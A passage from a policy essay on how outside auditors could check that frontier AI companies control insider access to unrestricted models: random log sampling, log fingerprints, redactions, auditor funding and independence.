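| 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
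| 1% | 39% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the log is complete and the company does not choose which records she reads. If someone has deleted the improper sessions, or the company hands over 300 records that it knows are clean, her chance of finding a breach is zero however many she reads. She also has to recognise a breach. If she would spot only half of them, reading 300 records gives her a 78% chance instead of 95%.

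The auditor can deal with the choice of records fairly easily. The company computes a fingerprint of the whole log and gives it to her before she draws the entry numbers at random. If anyone alters a record after learning that she has picked it, the fingerprint will no longer match.

The auditor will have a harder time establishing that the log is complete. She can look for gaps in the numbering and compare the log with the computing records. She also needs the company to keep old entries until she comes.

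Even a perfect sample will probably miss a single incident, though it is good at finding repeated misuse. If an executive misused the model in one of 10,000 sessions, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including that session. The automatic search might catch it if he had no approval. If a friend had approved the session, the auditor would probably need a tip from an employee.

When she leaves, she takes the log's fingerprint, the counts and the results of the five tests. The names, the notes on each session and the details of any successful test stay in the sealed enclosure, unless they implicate management. Her public statement might read like this, with invented figures:

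> In March, 23 people could request an unrestricted model, and we found no way for any of them to start one alone. We tried five times to get around the rule and failed each time. We checked 300 sessions at random and found a genuine approval for each, so it is unlikely that more than 1% of logged sessions lacked one. Declared projects accounted for 98% of computing time.

An attacker learns from this that 23 people are worth bribing, but not who they are. A rival learns almost nothing. The public learns that the rule seems to work and that 2% of the computing time is unexplained. Any secret project would be in that 2%. Brundage and colleagues want every such conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold, so this one would lapse when the company next changed its approval system.

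The company might ask her to cut something. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives two grounds for its redactions: the text would make misuse easier, or it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree the public benefit doesn't justify. Anthropic also asks reviewers who see the full version to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Both practices would suit this audit. The 2% figure might embarrass the company, but it would be hard to justify cutting it on either ground.

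### What companies could still object to

Every outsider is another possible way in, as the Mythos episode shows. But Anthropic had already offered the model to about 40 companies, and David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people there probably had access. Three auditors with no login to the model would add very little risk to it. They would add more risk to the security architecture, which far fewer outsiders see.

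A company could also argue that penalties won't deter an auditor who leaks from memory. After she leaves, its best protection is to change what she saw, for example by moving models and adjusting what sets off an alarm. It can't redesign its whole approval system after every audit, so some risk would remain.

The company has to weigh that risk against the danger of misuse that nobody checks for. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic admitted that its security was not yet good enough to stop sophisticated insiders. A company in that position already faces a serious risk from its own employees, and a few vetted visitors would increase it only slightly.

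### What sceptics could still object to

The company supplies the log, the computing records and the building, so a determined chief executive might fake the evidence. He might well succeed in an audit lasting a few months. But he would need help, because different people usually run the approval system, the logs and the computing meters, and any of them could expose the fraud. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected reporting channels and rewards for whistleblowers. As companies hand more of this work to AI systems, he may need fewer human helpers, which would make exposure less likely.

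Sceptics can also point to controls that were missing even though nobody had plotted to remove them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its biological filters were off, and later had to correct an earlier safety report. An auditor who only read the company's policies could have repeated the mistake. An auditor who used the contractors' platform to send a question the filters should have blocked would probably have discovered they were off, but only if she knew the platform existed. This is another reason to insist on a full list of systems before testing any of them.

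Another question is who pays the auditor and edits her report. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over the public safety reports on their models, which OpenAI calls system cards. Evaluators also need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the results. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but the hope of more work may still influence an evaluator.

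Better terms for auditors would help, such as METR's at Anthropic, where the company can't veto the findings. Having someone other than the executives hire the auditor would help more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to look after the company's public mission, could do something like this. The trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the one published in August 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

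Some sceptics worry more about the state than about the company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that outside evaluators have begun to work more closely with national-security bodies. An auditor who depends on officials is a poor safeguard against misuse that involves those officials.

A licensing board could reduce that dependence for ordinary commercial logs. The company could also admit a second auditor, from a different kind of institution with a different funding source, who would draw her own sample from the same fingerprinted log. A company or government that wanted to hide something would then have to corrupt or remove both auditors. Adding the second auditor would roughly double the number of outsiders who had seen the security architecture, so companies would have some reason to resist it.
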